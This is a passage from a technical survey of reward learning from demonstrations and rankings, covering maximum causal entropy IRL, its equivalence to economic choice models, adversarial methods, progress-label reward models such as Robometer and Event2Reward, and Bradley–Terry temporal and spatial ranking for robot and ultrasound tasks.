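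Barnes and colleagues also made the backward pass faster. The usual version starts with a value only at the destination and needs many rounds to spread it across the map. They started instead with the return of the best path from every state, which an ordinary route planner can find quickly and which is closer to the answer. Their final method follows the maximum-entropy policy for a set number of steps and then switches to the best path. It reduces to maximum-margin planning with zero steps and to maximum entropy with unlimited steps. Combined with the large linear reward and a neural network, it predicted 50.3 per cent of routes exactly, compared with 50.1 per cent for maximum entropy.

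### When outcomes are random

If actions can have several outcomes, the demonstrator no longer controls the whole trajectory. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled this with an approximation that multiplies exp(return) by the probability of the trajectory's transitions. They assumed the randomness had only a limited effect on behaviour.

The approximation can go badly wrong when this assumption fails. Suppose the robot can take a lift, with a certain return of 1, or a slippery ramp, with a return of 3 half the time and −3 the other half. The ramp's expected return is 0, so the lift is better. But the approximation gives the lift a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the ramp a weight of ½e³ + ½e⁻³ = 10.07, so it predicts that the robot takes the ramp 79 per cent of the time. The exponential gives the good outcome far more weight than the bad one, as if the robot could choose which of them occurs.

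Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias and trace it to the definition of entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of the entropy of the transitions and the entropy of the actions, given the states in which the demonstrator chose them. The demonstrator controls only the actions. Maximising the whole sum gives "bonus entropy", as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls it, for going to places where the environment is unpredictable. It may also produce a distribution that no policy could achieve, because the solution may not separate into a policy and the true transition rule, as *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) explains.

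Ziebart's 2010 repair was to maximise only the entropy of the actions, known as causal entropy. "Causal" means that each action may depend on the states so far but not on later ones, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) puts it. The algorithm changes in one place. In the backward pass, the 2008 approximation scores an action as

r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′),

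while the causal version scores it as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

It averages the values themselves rather than their exponentials. The lift now scores 1 and the ramp 0, so the predicted share for the ramp drops to 27 per cent. The error in the 2008 approximation matters for IRL because it also distorts the rewards inferred from behaviour. If a robot took the ramp on 27 per cent of trips, the approximation would assign the ramp a spurious extra penalty of 2.3 to account for its low use.

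*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical when outcomes are certain. A 2014 extension by Bloem and Bambos added discounting and tasks with no fixed end. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), multiplying V(s′) by γ in the causal formula then gives a policy that doesn't change over time.

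### The same model in economics

Economists reached these equations without mentioning entropy. Their dynamic discrete choice models represent whatever the observer cannot see as a bonus or cost on each action, called a shock, and the person picks the best action with the shocks included. The shocks are independent and usually follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. If Q(a) is the value of action a without its shock, the probability that a comes out best is

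exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(a′).

This is exactly the causal-entropy policy. The expected value of the best option, including its shock, is log Σ exp Q(a′) plus a constant, so the "soft" maximum in the backward pass is an ordinary maximum averaged over unobserved shocks.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves that maximum causal entropy IRL is equivalent to John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm from the 1980s. Rust's algorithm solves for the values under the current reward, changes the reward to make the observed choices more likely, and repeats. When the reward is linear in the features, the algorithm's gradient is the difference between observed and expected feature totals, as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

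The equivalence is useful because economists had also found ways to avoid solving the whole problem after every change to the reward. Hotz and Miller (1993) estimated directly from the data how often people choose each action in each state, and computed values from those frequencies. Their method does the slow part of the calculation once, after which each change to the reward takes only a matrix multiplication. The answer is approximate because the frequencies are estimates. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) improved the estimate by recomputing the policy from the fitted reward and repeating the process, and proved that this converges to Rust's solution if the first estimate is close enough.

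### Neural networks and adversarial training

The gradient doesn't require a linear reward. For any reward with adjustable parameters, Sanghvi and colleagues' version subtracts the expected visits to each state and action from the observed visits, multiplies each difference by the effect of the parameters on the reward there, and sums the results. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun used this with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method that could also learn which features mattered. Later researchers used deep networks, which can represent combinations such as "red and striped" without a designer listing them, but the likelihood may then have peaks lower than the highest one. The gain in accuracy can also be small. In Barnes and colleagues' nine areas, replacing the small linear reward with a network raised the accuracy of maximum entropy on driving routes only from 45.2 to 45.4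 per cent.

Robots with continuous movements pose a harder problem, because the two passes cannot visit every state. Most later methods train a policy to produce sample trajectories and use these to estimate the expected visits. The problem then becomes a contest,

minimise over r, maximise over π: E_π[return] + H(π) − E_expert[return],

where H is the causal entropy. The policy tries to earn as much as possible while staying random, and the reward changes to make the expert look better than the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as the basis of both causal-entropy IRL and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

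GAIL replaces the reward with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Suppose the expert takes the corridor on 90 per cent of trips and the policy does so on 60 per cent. The best discriminator outputs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 for the corridor and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 for the yard, which pushes the policy towards the corridor. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it contains no reward to inspect or transfer.

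Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, gives the discriminator a form that retains the reward:

D = exp(F) / (exp(F) + π(a | s)), where F = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5, but this now requires exp(F) to equal π(a | s), so F equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. If transitions are deterministic, this logarithm under the causal-entropy policy is r + γV(s′) − V(s). F has the same form, with g in place of the reward r and h in place of the soft value V. The h terms are potential shaping, and AIRL learns them separately so that they can be discarded.

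In the example, the robot is rewarded for entering a state, so g would apply to the state it enters. The numbers below are calculated without discounting.

| Move | Log-probability (F) | Reward | Value of next state minus value of current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door to corridor | −0.47 | 0 | 1 − 1.47 = −0.47 |
| Door to yard | −0.97 | −0.5 | 1 − 1.47 = −0.47 |
| Corridor or yard to dock | 0 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

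A method that kept only F would give the dock no reward, because a robot with one available move reveals nothing by making it. Splitting F can restore the reward, but not uniquely in this example, because adding 10 to the dock's reward and to h at the other three states would produce the same F. Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL finds the reward, up to a constant, when the reward depends only on the state, each move has a predictable outcome, and the sets of states that the robot can reach in one move overlap enough. This example fails the last condition because no state leads directly to both the corridor and the dock.

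### How quickly the estimate improves

Until recently, the known bounds on the excess error of entropy-based IRL shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a rate of 1/n, so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduces the bound by a factor of about a hundred rather than ten. The result covers the excess difference between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories. It also covers the squared error in the weights, measured so that a weight counts for more when changing it would change behaviour more.

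The proof requires a reward that is linear in bounded features, a fixed number of steps, and a minimum number of demonstrations. It also excludes features whose weights could change without affecting behaviour, such as docking in the robot example. The demonstrations do not have to cover every state, and the expert does not have to fit the model exactly. If the expert does not fit, the bound compares the learner with the best available fit. If outcomes are certain and the expert fits the model, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

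Two ways of fitting the model agree when outcomes are deterministic but differ when they are random. Suppose the robot took the ramp ten times and got the good outcome eight times. The first method, which optimises the reward and policy against each other, matches the observed feature totals, so the reward it recovers reflects some of this luck as if it were preference. The second maximises the likelihood of the robot's actions. It avoids this problem because that likelihood doesn't depend on how the ramp turned out, but its objective can have local maxima that aren't the global maximum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both efficient with data and practical to compute when outcomes are random. Their paper contains no experiments.

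### Avoiding the policy loop

In many of these methods, retraining a policy after each change to the reward takes most of the computing time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train each component in turn in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They begin with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise, in small steps, into an action like the expert's. The network learns which small changes to an action would make it more likely. Under the maximum-entropy model, these changes also increase Q, so they show how Q varies between actions in the same state.

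The expert's action probabilities don't determine how Q differs between states, because adding any number b(s) to every action's value in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Chen and colleagues choose b by preferring small rewards and setting the value of final states to zero. They then compute the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′). Changing b changes this reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping with −b as the potential. The method therefore selects one of many rewards that explain the expert's behavior equally well, and the preference for small rewards influences which one.

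In tests on mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand and a block-pushing task, training took 0.4 to 1.9 hours, including time for the diffusion policy. This was roughly two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative on each task. The average correlation with the true reward was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the next best method and 0.66 for AIRL. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the method learns Q near recorded expert actions. The method also needs a separate set of recordings from a simple reference policy.

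Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, alternates between updating a reward and a Q-function, with no separate policy in the loop. With Q held fixed, the likelihood of the expert's actions doesn't depend on the reward, so Park instead trains the reward to equal Q(s, a) minus the discounted soft value of the next state. If Q fitted the current reward perfectly, this step would leave the reward unchanged. Information about the expert's behaviour enters through a penalty on Q that favours recorded actions over others, equal to the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions under the maximum-entropy policy. With a single demonstration, the method beat three imitation methods on three of four simulated walking and running tasks. Park's proof of convergence assumes most of what it needs to show, namely that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together.

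### Demonstrations for language models

Language-model training uses the same mathematics. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of responses that experts wrote, which makes it a form of behaviour cloning. The IRL version maximises the same likelihood, but requires the model's policy to have the form

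π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α),

where π_ref is the model before this training and α controls how far the policy may move from it. If π_ref treats all responses equally and the reward is linear in features, maximising the likelihood is the same problem as maximising entropy while matching the experts' features. This is the 2008 derivation applied to text.

The requirement makes a difference only if it restricts the reward. Without a restriction, almost any policy π is optimal for the reward r = α log(π/π_ref), so IRL has the same solution as fine-tuning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this equivalence. Using a smaller class of rewards can help when the expert's goal is simple but the behaviour is complicated. Cloning has the advantage when the behaviour is simple to describe and no reward in the class explains it.

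Zeng and colleagues expect IRL to generalise better, partly because the errors of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the task's length. But they cite a newer result in which cloning doesn't get worse on long tasks, provided the training minimises its loss exactly. Text suits both methods because adding a word to a sentence always has the same outcome, so there are no random transitions to deal with. Their algorithm trains a reward to score expert responses above the model's own, uses reinforcement learning to improve the model against that reward, and repeats both steps. Unlike fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers, this gives the model feedback on responses that no expert wrote.

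## Rewards that rise steadily with time

Maximum-entropy methods have to work out what a demonstrator could have done instead, which takes a model of the environment or a lot of trial and error. The time-linear model needs only the recording. If a demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label

t/T,

so frame 30 of 120 gets 0.25 and the last frame gets 1. A network's prediction of this label for a new image serves as the score.

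Angelov and colleagues built their 2019 score for a two-armed robot that had to fit a gear onto a peg. They assumed that progress never reverses during a demonstration. The robot already had separate controllers for picking up the gear, carrying it to the other hand and inserting it. To choose between them, it predicted the image each available controller would lead to after ten steps, scored that image, and ran the controller with the highest score. Five demonstrations of the whole task were enough to train the score, though the insertion controller needed another 50. The robot completed the assembly in all ten trials. Motion planning alone succeeded in one of ten, because it couldn't adjust to small differences in how the gripper held the gear.

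This test was easy because the score only had to rank three options, and no learning algorithm was searching for behaviour that would raise it. Even so, in a simulated task, errors in the score did more harm than errors in the predictions of where each controller would lead. The score also depended on the camera. At one point during an insertion, the view from the robot's head was too coarse to show progress, the left forearm camera gave too high a score, and only the right forearm camera gave a suitably low one.

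### What the labels assume

The formula t/T treats every frame as an equal amount of progress. If an operator pauses for four seconds in a ten-second recording, the pause counts as 40 per cent of the task. The formula also gives the last frame the highest reward, which is wrong if the operator finishes and then leaves the camera running. The same state can also get different rewards in demonstrations that are paced differently. A cup halfway to the shelf might get 0.2 if the operator carries it quickly and places it slowly, but 0.4 if the operator carries it slowly and places it quickly.

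A network that minimises squared error learns the average label for each image, so differences in speed partly cancel over many demonstrations. But Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that if the same view appears at 0.2 and again at 0.8, the network predicts 0.5, which may match neither stage of the task. Angelov and colleagues had their network predict a distribution of scores instead of a single number, partly to cope with demonstrations of different lengths.

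Exploratory demonstrations are harder to learn from. If an ultrasound operator searches an empty region just before finding the tumour, the images of that region get high labels because they came late. Averaging across demonstrations corrects this only if other operators searched the same region earlier.

Time labels are easy to obtain because every recording of a success supplies one per frame. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour, and count normalised time among the labels that need little further annotation. They accept that achievement advances with time in successful demonstrations, but a robot learning by trial and error mostly produces unsuccessful attempts.

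### Robometer

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model meant to work across many tasks and robots without retraining. Robometer builds on a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text together. Given a written instruction and a video, it estimates progress at each frame from that frame and the earlier ones.

The progress target is t/T. The network predicts it by giving a probability to each of ten evenly spaced bins between 0 and 1. A target 30 per cent of the way from one bin's centre to the next puts a probability of 0.7 on the first bin and 0.3 on the second. Training penalises the network for giving these bins low probability. The estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities, so it can still fall between two plausible stages.

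Operators often keep recording after the task is done, so the researchers watched ten trajectories from each data source and marked where the task was complete. They took the point by which 90 per cent of those trajectories had finished, usually 80 to 95 per cent of the way through, and gave every later frame a progress label of 1. This took about two minutes per source. Where stopping times varied too much, they dropped the progress labels and used the recordings only for comparisons.

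A second output, the success head, estimates whether the task is complete. Its training labels are 0 for frames well before completion and 1 for frames after it. Training skips the frames just before completion because their correct label is unclear. A robot can use the success head's estimate to decide when to end an attempt.

Failed attempts need different treatment, because t/T would label the last frame of a failure as a finished task. For these, Robometer learns from comparisons. It takes two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Both have eight frames, so that length gives no clue to quality. The pairs come from three places:

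- a success and a failure at the same task;
- a video of the requested task and a video of a different one, which gets a progress label of 0 throughout;
- a demonstration and a copy of it with part of the video played backwards, which gets falling progress labels.

People don't have to judge any of these pairs. The network takes both videos as input at once, whereas the usual logistic model of comparisons scores each one separately.

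The training data contain just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with some human video. About 140,000 of the trajectories come from collections that include failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the model on successful, partly successful and failed attempts that they recorded in new scenes. The table gives averages over six test sets.

| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts | Success minus failure |
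|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failures | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first measure is the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos. The 0.81 is low because of one small test set where the correlation was 0.20. It was at least 0.89 in the other five, and the overall figure in the paper's main results is 0.93. The second measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs of attempts that the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. The third is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

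With progress labels alone, the network followed successful videos well in most test sets but gave failures almost the same final score as successes. Adding comparisons helped even when the training data included no real failures. In a smaller experiment in simulation, the ranking measure also rose, from 0.63 to 0.74 with comparisons and to 0.92 with both comparisons and failed attempts. Removing the backwards videos lowered the ranking measure on the new scenes from 0.64 to 0.48, a larger drop than from removing either of the other kinds of pair.

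The full model was also useful as a reward. After 45 minutes of practice with it, a pretrained robot policy's success rate at taking a bowl out of a crowded dish rack had risen from 20 to 85 per cent. The policy reached 55 per cent with RoboReward, a competing model that scores attempts from 1 to 5. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

### When elapsed time and progress part

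A high correlation with elapsed time can't show that a score tracks progress, because a clock would correlate perfectly. Liang, Lin and colleagues included such a clock in a test of 27 evaluators, some specialised reward models and others general-purpose AI models. Their 1,117 videos show five robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies, with failures that arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed each part of a task and when a completed part came undone. Fixed rules turned these marks into a reference score, which fell at least once in more than half of the attempts. In one attempt, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf, and the reference score dropped to zero.

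The clock's correlation with time was 1.000, higher than any evaluator's. The clock scored zero at both ranking finished attempts and detecting falls in progress.

Robometer's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with time. From one second to the next, it detected 87 per cent of the rises in the reference score but only 26 per cent of the falls, and 18 per cent of the falls it predicted were real. This is better than guessing, since only about one in ten of the changes were falls, but a robot that learned from these scores would often be rewarded for undoing its own work. Liang, Lin and colleagues also studied attempts in which progress reversed or the task ended unfinished. Nearly two-thirds of the evaluators gave scores that followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task on most of these attempts.

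Time labels do not explain all of this. RoboReward, which learns from grades, recognised only 4 per cent of falls. VLAC-Cut trained on attempts with setbacks and recoveries, and it had the best balance of hits and false alarms among the specialised models given a single camera view, yet it recognised only 27 per cent of falls. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames at a time, recognised 36 per cent. Some failures are hard to see. A misplaced object, for example, looks much like a correctly placed one unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction. Robometer recognised at most half of the falls that followed wrong placements, but more than half of the cases where a robot achieved something and then lost it.

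Robometer's final scores were more reliable than its moment-to-moment scores. The 10% of attempts it scored highest had about twice the completion rate of a random selection. Robometer is therefore useful for choosing which recordings to keep for training, even if its moment-to-moment scores are a poor basis for reward.

One response, from Wang and colleagues, is to correct the labels by dividing each task into stages, such as grasping, scanning and storing a medicine bottle, and giving each stage a fixed share of the progress. Fast and slow demonstrations then have the same label at each stage boundary. Labels rise in a straight line within a stage. If an annotator has marked an error, they fall until the error ends, then rise to reach the stage's final value by the time the stage ends.

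Suppose a stage lasts 100 frames and covers progress from 0 to 0.5, and the robot drops the bottle at frame 40 and has dealt with the error by frame 60. The labels climb by 0.005 per frame to 0.2, fall at the same rate to 0.1, and then climb by 0.01 per frame to 0.5. If the labels ignored the error, frame 60 would have a label of 0.3. Annotators mark when the error starts and ends, but the rate of the fall is a convention, so a long fumble lowers the label more than a quick, disastrous drop.

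The dataset has 3,156 recordings of two tasks. All end in success, though 263 include mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained SARM, an earlier design, and their own model, REMORA, on the corrected labels. REMORA keeps a running memory of what the cameras have shown. It also predicts a distribution over progress and picks the peak nearest its previous estimate, which avoids blurring two stages together. On the bottle task, picking this peak instead of the median cut REMORA's average error from 0.060 to 0.033. SARM's average error was 0.035, and it ordered the frames slightly better than REMORA.

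These results show that a network can learn labels that sometimes fall, but they are weak evidence about time labels because neither model trained on time alone. The averages also cover whole recordings, and errors took up only about 3 per cent of the bottle task's annotated frames and appeared in just one of the 196 parcel-handling tests. A model could therefore miss every error and still have a low average.

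### Adding events to time labels

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It argues that a score trained on elapsed time may keep rising while a robot stalls or undoes its progress, and so reward the actions that caused the setback. The paper uses the predicted progress p as a potential, adding γp(next) − p(now) to the ordinary reward for finishing the task. If a robot drops a cup and the score rises from 0.60 to 0.62, the added term rewards the drop by about 0.02, ignoring discounting. If the score fell to 0.30 instead, the term would penalize the drop by 0.30. Since potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, a bad score should in principle only slow learning, though on a real robot slower learning can determine whether training works at all.

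Nobody can say exactly how much progress remains after a cup falls, but it's clearly less than just before. Event2Reward learns from judgments of this kind. Annotators mark stalls, setbacks and recoveries, and training penalises predictions that contradict them. For a setback followed by a recovery, the penalty on a frame during the setback is

max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²,

where m is a margin set by the training rule. If the model gives 0.6 before the drop and 0.7 after the recovery, and m is 0.1, any prediction above 0.5 during the setback incurs a penalty. A prediction of 0.65 costs 0.15², or 0.0225. Successful recordings without such events keep their ordinary time labels.

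The annotations come from a collection of about 100,000 recordings. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled events independently, and a third party reviewed disagreements. On one subset of 8,146 recordings, the model and the human annotators agreed on the main type of event 88 per cent of the time.

Nie and colleagues started from one network trained on time labels and continued its training in different ways to isolate the effect of the labels. They then used each version to train a simulated robot arm on four tasks and measured the arm's success rate, averaged over all of its training.

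| Continued training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% |
| Time labels and comparisons of whole trajectories | 19.4% |
| Time labels and events | 36.7% |

Comparisons of whole trajectories didn't help here, although they had greatly improved Robometer's rankings. The two findings are compatible because knowing which of two attempts was better helps a model rank attempts but doesn't show when an attempt went wrong. Shaping depends on that timing, since it rewards changes from moment to moment. The experiment covers only four tasks, and the version with comparisons was not Robometer itself.

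A broader test compared the complete systems on 40 simulated tasks. Average success was 44 per cent with a reward only for finishing the task, 48 per cent with Robometer and 63 per cent with Event2Reward. In two of the four groups of tasks, Robometer did worse than the finishing reward alone. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, Event2Reward reached 60 per cent on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 38 per cent for Robometer and 23 per cent for the finishing reward alone. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90, 82 and 67 per cent. These comparisons are less controlled than the four-task experiment because Event2Reward uses a newer vision-language model and different pretraining data.

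The same work also contains good evidence in favour of time labels, which give the scores a usable scale. When Nie and colleagues continued training the network on events alone, it got the direction of change right more often than any other version, in 59 per cent of the comparisons drawn from recordings with lasting setbacks. It was right in 42 per cent with time labels alone and in 54 per cent with both. But the events-only scores were all close to zero and varied by only about 0.002 within a recording, too little to give a robot useful feedback, and the resulting policies did worse than those trained with both.

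Elapsed time can also label large amounts of data. Before training on any events, Event2Reward trained on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human video, using elapsed time as the progress label. Adapting it to a new real-world task took five successful recordings and five flawed ones, and a person needed about a minute to mark the events in the flawed ones.

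## Rewards learned from rankings

A ranking gives only an order, such as which of two frames came later or which of two attempts went better. It assumes less than a time label, which specifies exactly how much progress a frame represents. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each state, so a ranking method also needs a rule that turns comparisons into scores.

### The logistic model of comparisons

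The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each item x a score u(x) and assumes that

P(x beats y) = exp u(x) / (exp u(x) + exp u(y)) = σ(u(x) − u(y)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 3 wins 95 per cent. Only differences matter, so the scores are fixed only up to an added constant.

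The Bradley–Terry model is the maximum-entropy formula applied to a choice between two options. Fang, Han and colleagues note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) that economists get the same probabilities by adding an independent Gumbel-distributed shock to each option's utility.

To fit the scores, a learner minimises the loss

−log σ(u(winner) − u(loser)),

added up over all comparisons. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the winner leads by 3, and 3.05 when the winner trails by 3. If x wins three comparisons out of four, the loss is lowest when σ(u(x) − u(y)) = 0.75, which means a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

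If x wins all four, the loss has no lowest point. A gap of 10 fits better than a gap of 3, and a gap of 100 fits better still, so the scores drift apart for as long as the fitting continues. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes the same failure when one item beats every other, which makes its best-fitting score infinite. Ford found the exact condition for a finite answer in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it using a graph with an arrow from each winner to each item it has beaten. The scores are finite, and unique apart from the added constant, only if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other.

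A prior can give the scores definite values when this condition fails. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses a prior equivalent to giving each item two imaginary comparisons, one won and one lost, against an opponent whose score is 0. With this prior, four straight wins by one item over another produce a gap of about 2 between their scores, and forty produce a gap of about 4. Neural networks are usually trained with a penalty for large weights instead. In both cases the size of the gap depends partly on the designer's choice, as the size of the mud penalty did in the maximum-entropy model.

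### Ranking the moments of one demonstration

Temporal ranking has this problem. If later frames always win, the last frame of a recording never loses and the first never wins. Probabilistic temporal ranking, which Burke and colleagues designed for exploratory demonstrations, avoids infinite scores by making similar images share their scores. The method has five steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on the images. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a short list of numbers while the other rebuilds the image from the list.
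2. Sample pairs of frames, always taking both from the same demonstration.
3. Label the later frame as the winner.
4. Find scores that make these labels likely under the logistic model, subject to a Gaussian process prior. The prior assumes that images with similar lists have similar scores, and it pulls all scores towards zero.
5. To score a new image, compress it and predict its score from those of the training images it resembles.

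Nobody has to judge any images, and 100 frames provide 4,950 pairs. The assumption behind step 3 is that people usually act to improve their situation. As evidence, Burke and colleagues cite a study in which people feeling for hard lumps in soft tissue searched widely at first, then refined their search with small circular movements once they found a lump.

The fitted score can fall during a recording even though every label favours the later frame. Suppose an ultrasound recording has four frames that show empty gel, the tumour, empty gel and the tumour. If the two gel frames look identical, they must share a score, and so must the two tumour frames. Two of the six pairs then compare identical images and carry no information. The tumour comes later in three of the other four pairs and the gel in one, so without the prior, the tumour's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the gel's. The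 score therefore drops by that amount when the tumour leaves the view and recovers when it returns.

This requires both similarity between frames and noise in the labels. If every frame had its own score, nothing would contradict the time order and the score would rise from start to finish. No scores could satisfy all four informative pairs if every label had to be right. The sigmoid gives the one reversed pair a probability of one quarter. The Gaussian process also allows extra noise in the score of each training image.

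Averaged time labels would also fall in this case, from 0.75 for the tumour to 0.5 for the gel. The two methods differ more when demonstrators work at different speeds. Suppose one operator records nine frames of gel and reaches the tumour in the tenth, while another finds it in the second frame and stays on it for the remaining eight. Time labels give the slow operator's last gel frame 0.9 and the quick operator's first tumour frame 0.2. Temporal ranking never compares these two frames, and it ranks the tumour higher in every informative pair within each recording.

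For larger datasets, Burke and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a wide neural network and train it together with the autoencoder. This version loses the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates, which a robot could use to avoid unfamiliar images. Neither version suits tasks without an end goal. A robot that runs steadily looks much the same early and late in a recording, and the learned reward produced poor policies in simulated running tasks.

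### Guarding against exploitation

*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) applies the same loss to pairs of video frames and then trains a policy on the resulting scores. This creates a further risk because the ranking network is trained only on the demonstrator's states. Its scores for other states are extrapolations, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards states where those scores are too high. In a maze with two walls, the network gave high scores to areas that none of the 20 demonstrations had entered, and following increasing scores did not necessarily lead to the exit.

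Their remedy is a classifier like GAIL's, which estimates the probability D(s) that a state s came from a demonstration and not from the policy. The reward is

log p(s) + α log[D(s) / (1 − D(s))],

where p(s) is the probability, under the ranking model, that s beats the starting state, and α sets the weight of the guard. Take α = 1. An unfamiliar state with p = 0.95 and D = 0.1 gets a reward of −0.05 − 2.20 = −2.25. A familiar state with p = 0.6 and D = 0.5 gets −0.51, so the policy prefers it despite its lower progress score. Once the policy visits the same states as the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere and only the progress term remains.

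On a real robot arm, Yang and colleagues compared the method with GAIL, which is close to their own method without the ranking term.

| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Pushing past an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
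| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

The ranking term helped most on tasks where a robot is unlikely to succeed by chance, and even those took less than two hours of practice. Results were more mixed in simulation, where Rank2Reward clearly led on four of eight tabletop tasks, but a method that matches whole trajectories did better at pushing an object and opening a door.

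The guard penalises anything that looks unlike the demonstrations, including better ways of doing the task and harmless changes in the background. Rank2Reward also assumes that demonstrations are optimal and make progress at every step, which is a stricter assumption than Burke and colleagues make. Yang and colleagues base the progress assumption on the reward being positive in every state, but a positive reward doesn't guarantee rising value. For example, if the reward is always 1 and the task never ends, the discounted value is the same at every step.

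### Comparing frames from different demonstrations

In *Intelligent Robotic Sonographer*, Jiang, Bi, Burke and colleagues (2023) object that ranking pairs of views from the same recording introduces bias. If the probe crosses the tumour early in a search, temporal ranking labels that view as worse than all the empty views that follow. Temporal ranking also gives the last view in each recording the highest score, which is a problem when many endings are correct. For example, a sonographer can view a blood vessel lengthwise from any point along it, but temporal ranking tends to favour a single point.

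Their alternative, global spatial ranking, ranks frames by the position of the probe instead of by time. The closer the probe is, in position and angle, to where it finished in that recording, the higher the frame ranks. Frames from different recordings can also be compared. An early glimpse of the tumour now ranks above a later empty view because the probe was closer to its final position. Five recordings of 100 frames provide 124,750 pairs, compared with 24,750 if both frames must come from the same recording.

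The robot needs these positions only for training. Afterwards the network scores images without them, so it still works if the patient lies somewhere else. Since every final frame has a distance of zero, the method treats all endings as equally good. To reduce the effect of bad endings, Jiang and colleagues discard demonstrations that end unusually far from the others.

In tests on a 20 by 20 grid with a few inefficient demonstrations and one target cell, policies trained on the spatial ranking reached the target in 72.0 per cent of 400 trials, compared with 47.0 per cent for the temporal ranking. With a line of five target cells, the figures were 84.5 and 33.2 per cent. Policies trained on the true reward reached the target in 99.3 per cent of trials with one target cell and 100 per cent with five. A grid suits the spatial method because distance from the target closely matches the number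 of moves left. This may not hold in a building, where a robot could be a few centimetres from its goal but on the wrong side of a wall.

In ultrasound, the harder problem was transfer to new anatomy. The basic network scored the final view of an unfamiliar artificial vessel at 0.01 out of 1. Jiang and colleagues raised this to 1.0 by training two encoders, one for the anatomy and one for the image style, and penalising information shared by the two. They also trained the system on neck-artery scans from three volunteers and tested it on three others. The final views scored 0.99 each, up from 0.82, 0.65 and 0.67.

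A robot used the improved scores to position a probe over an artificial vessel, a chicken heart and a lamb kidney. Its average errors were 0.9 to 2.4 millimetres in position and 3.0 to 4.4 degrees in angle. The robot did not scan the volunteers by itself, and one expert provided both the training demonstrations and the human comparison.

### Preferences between short clips

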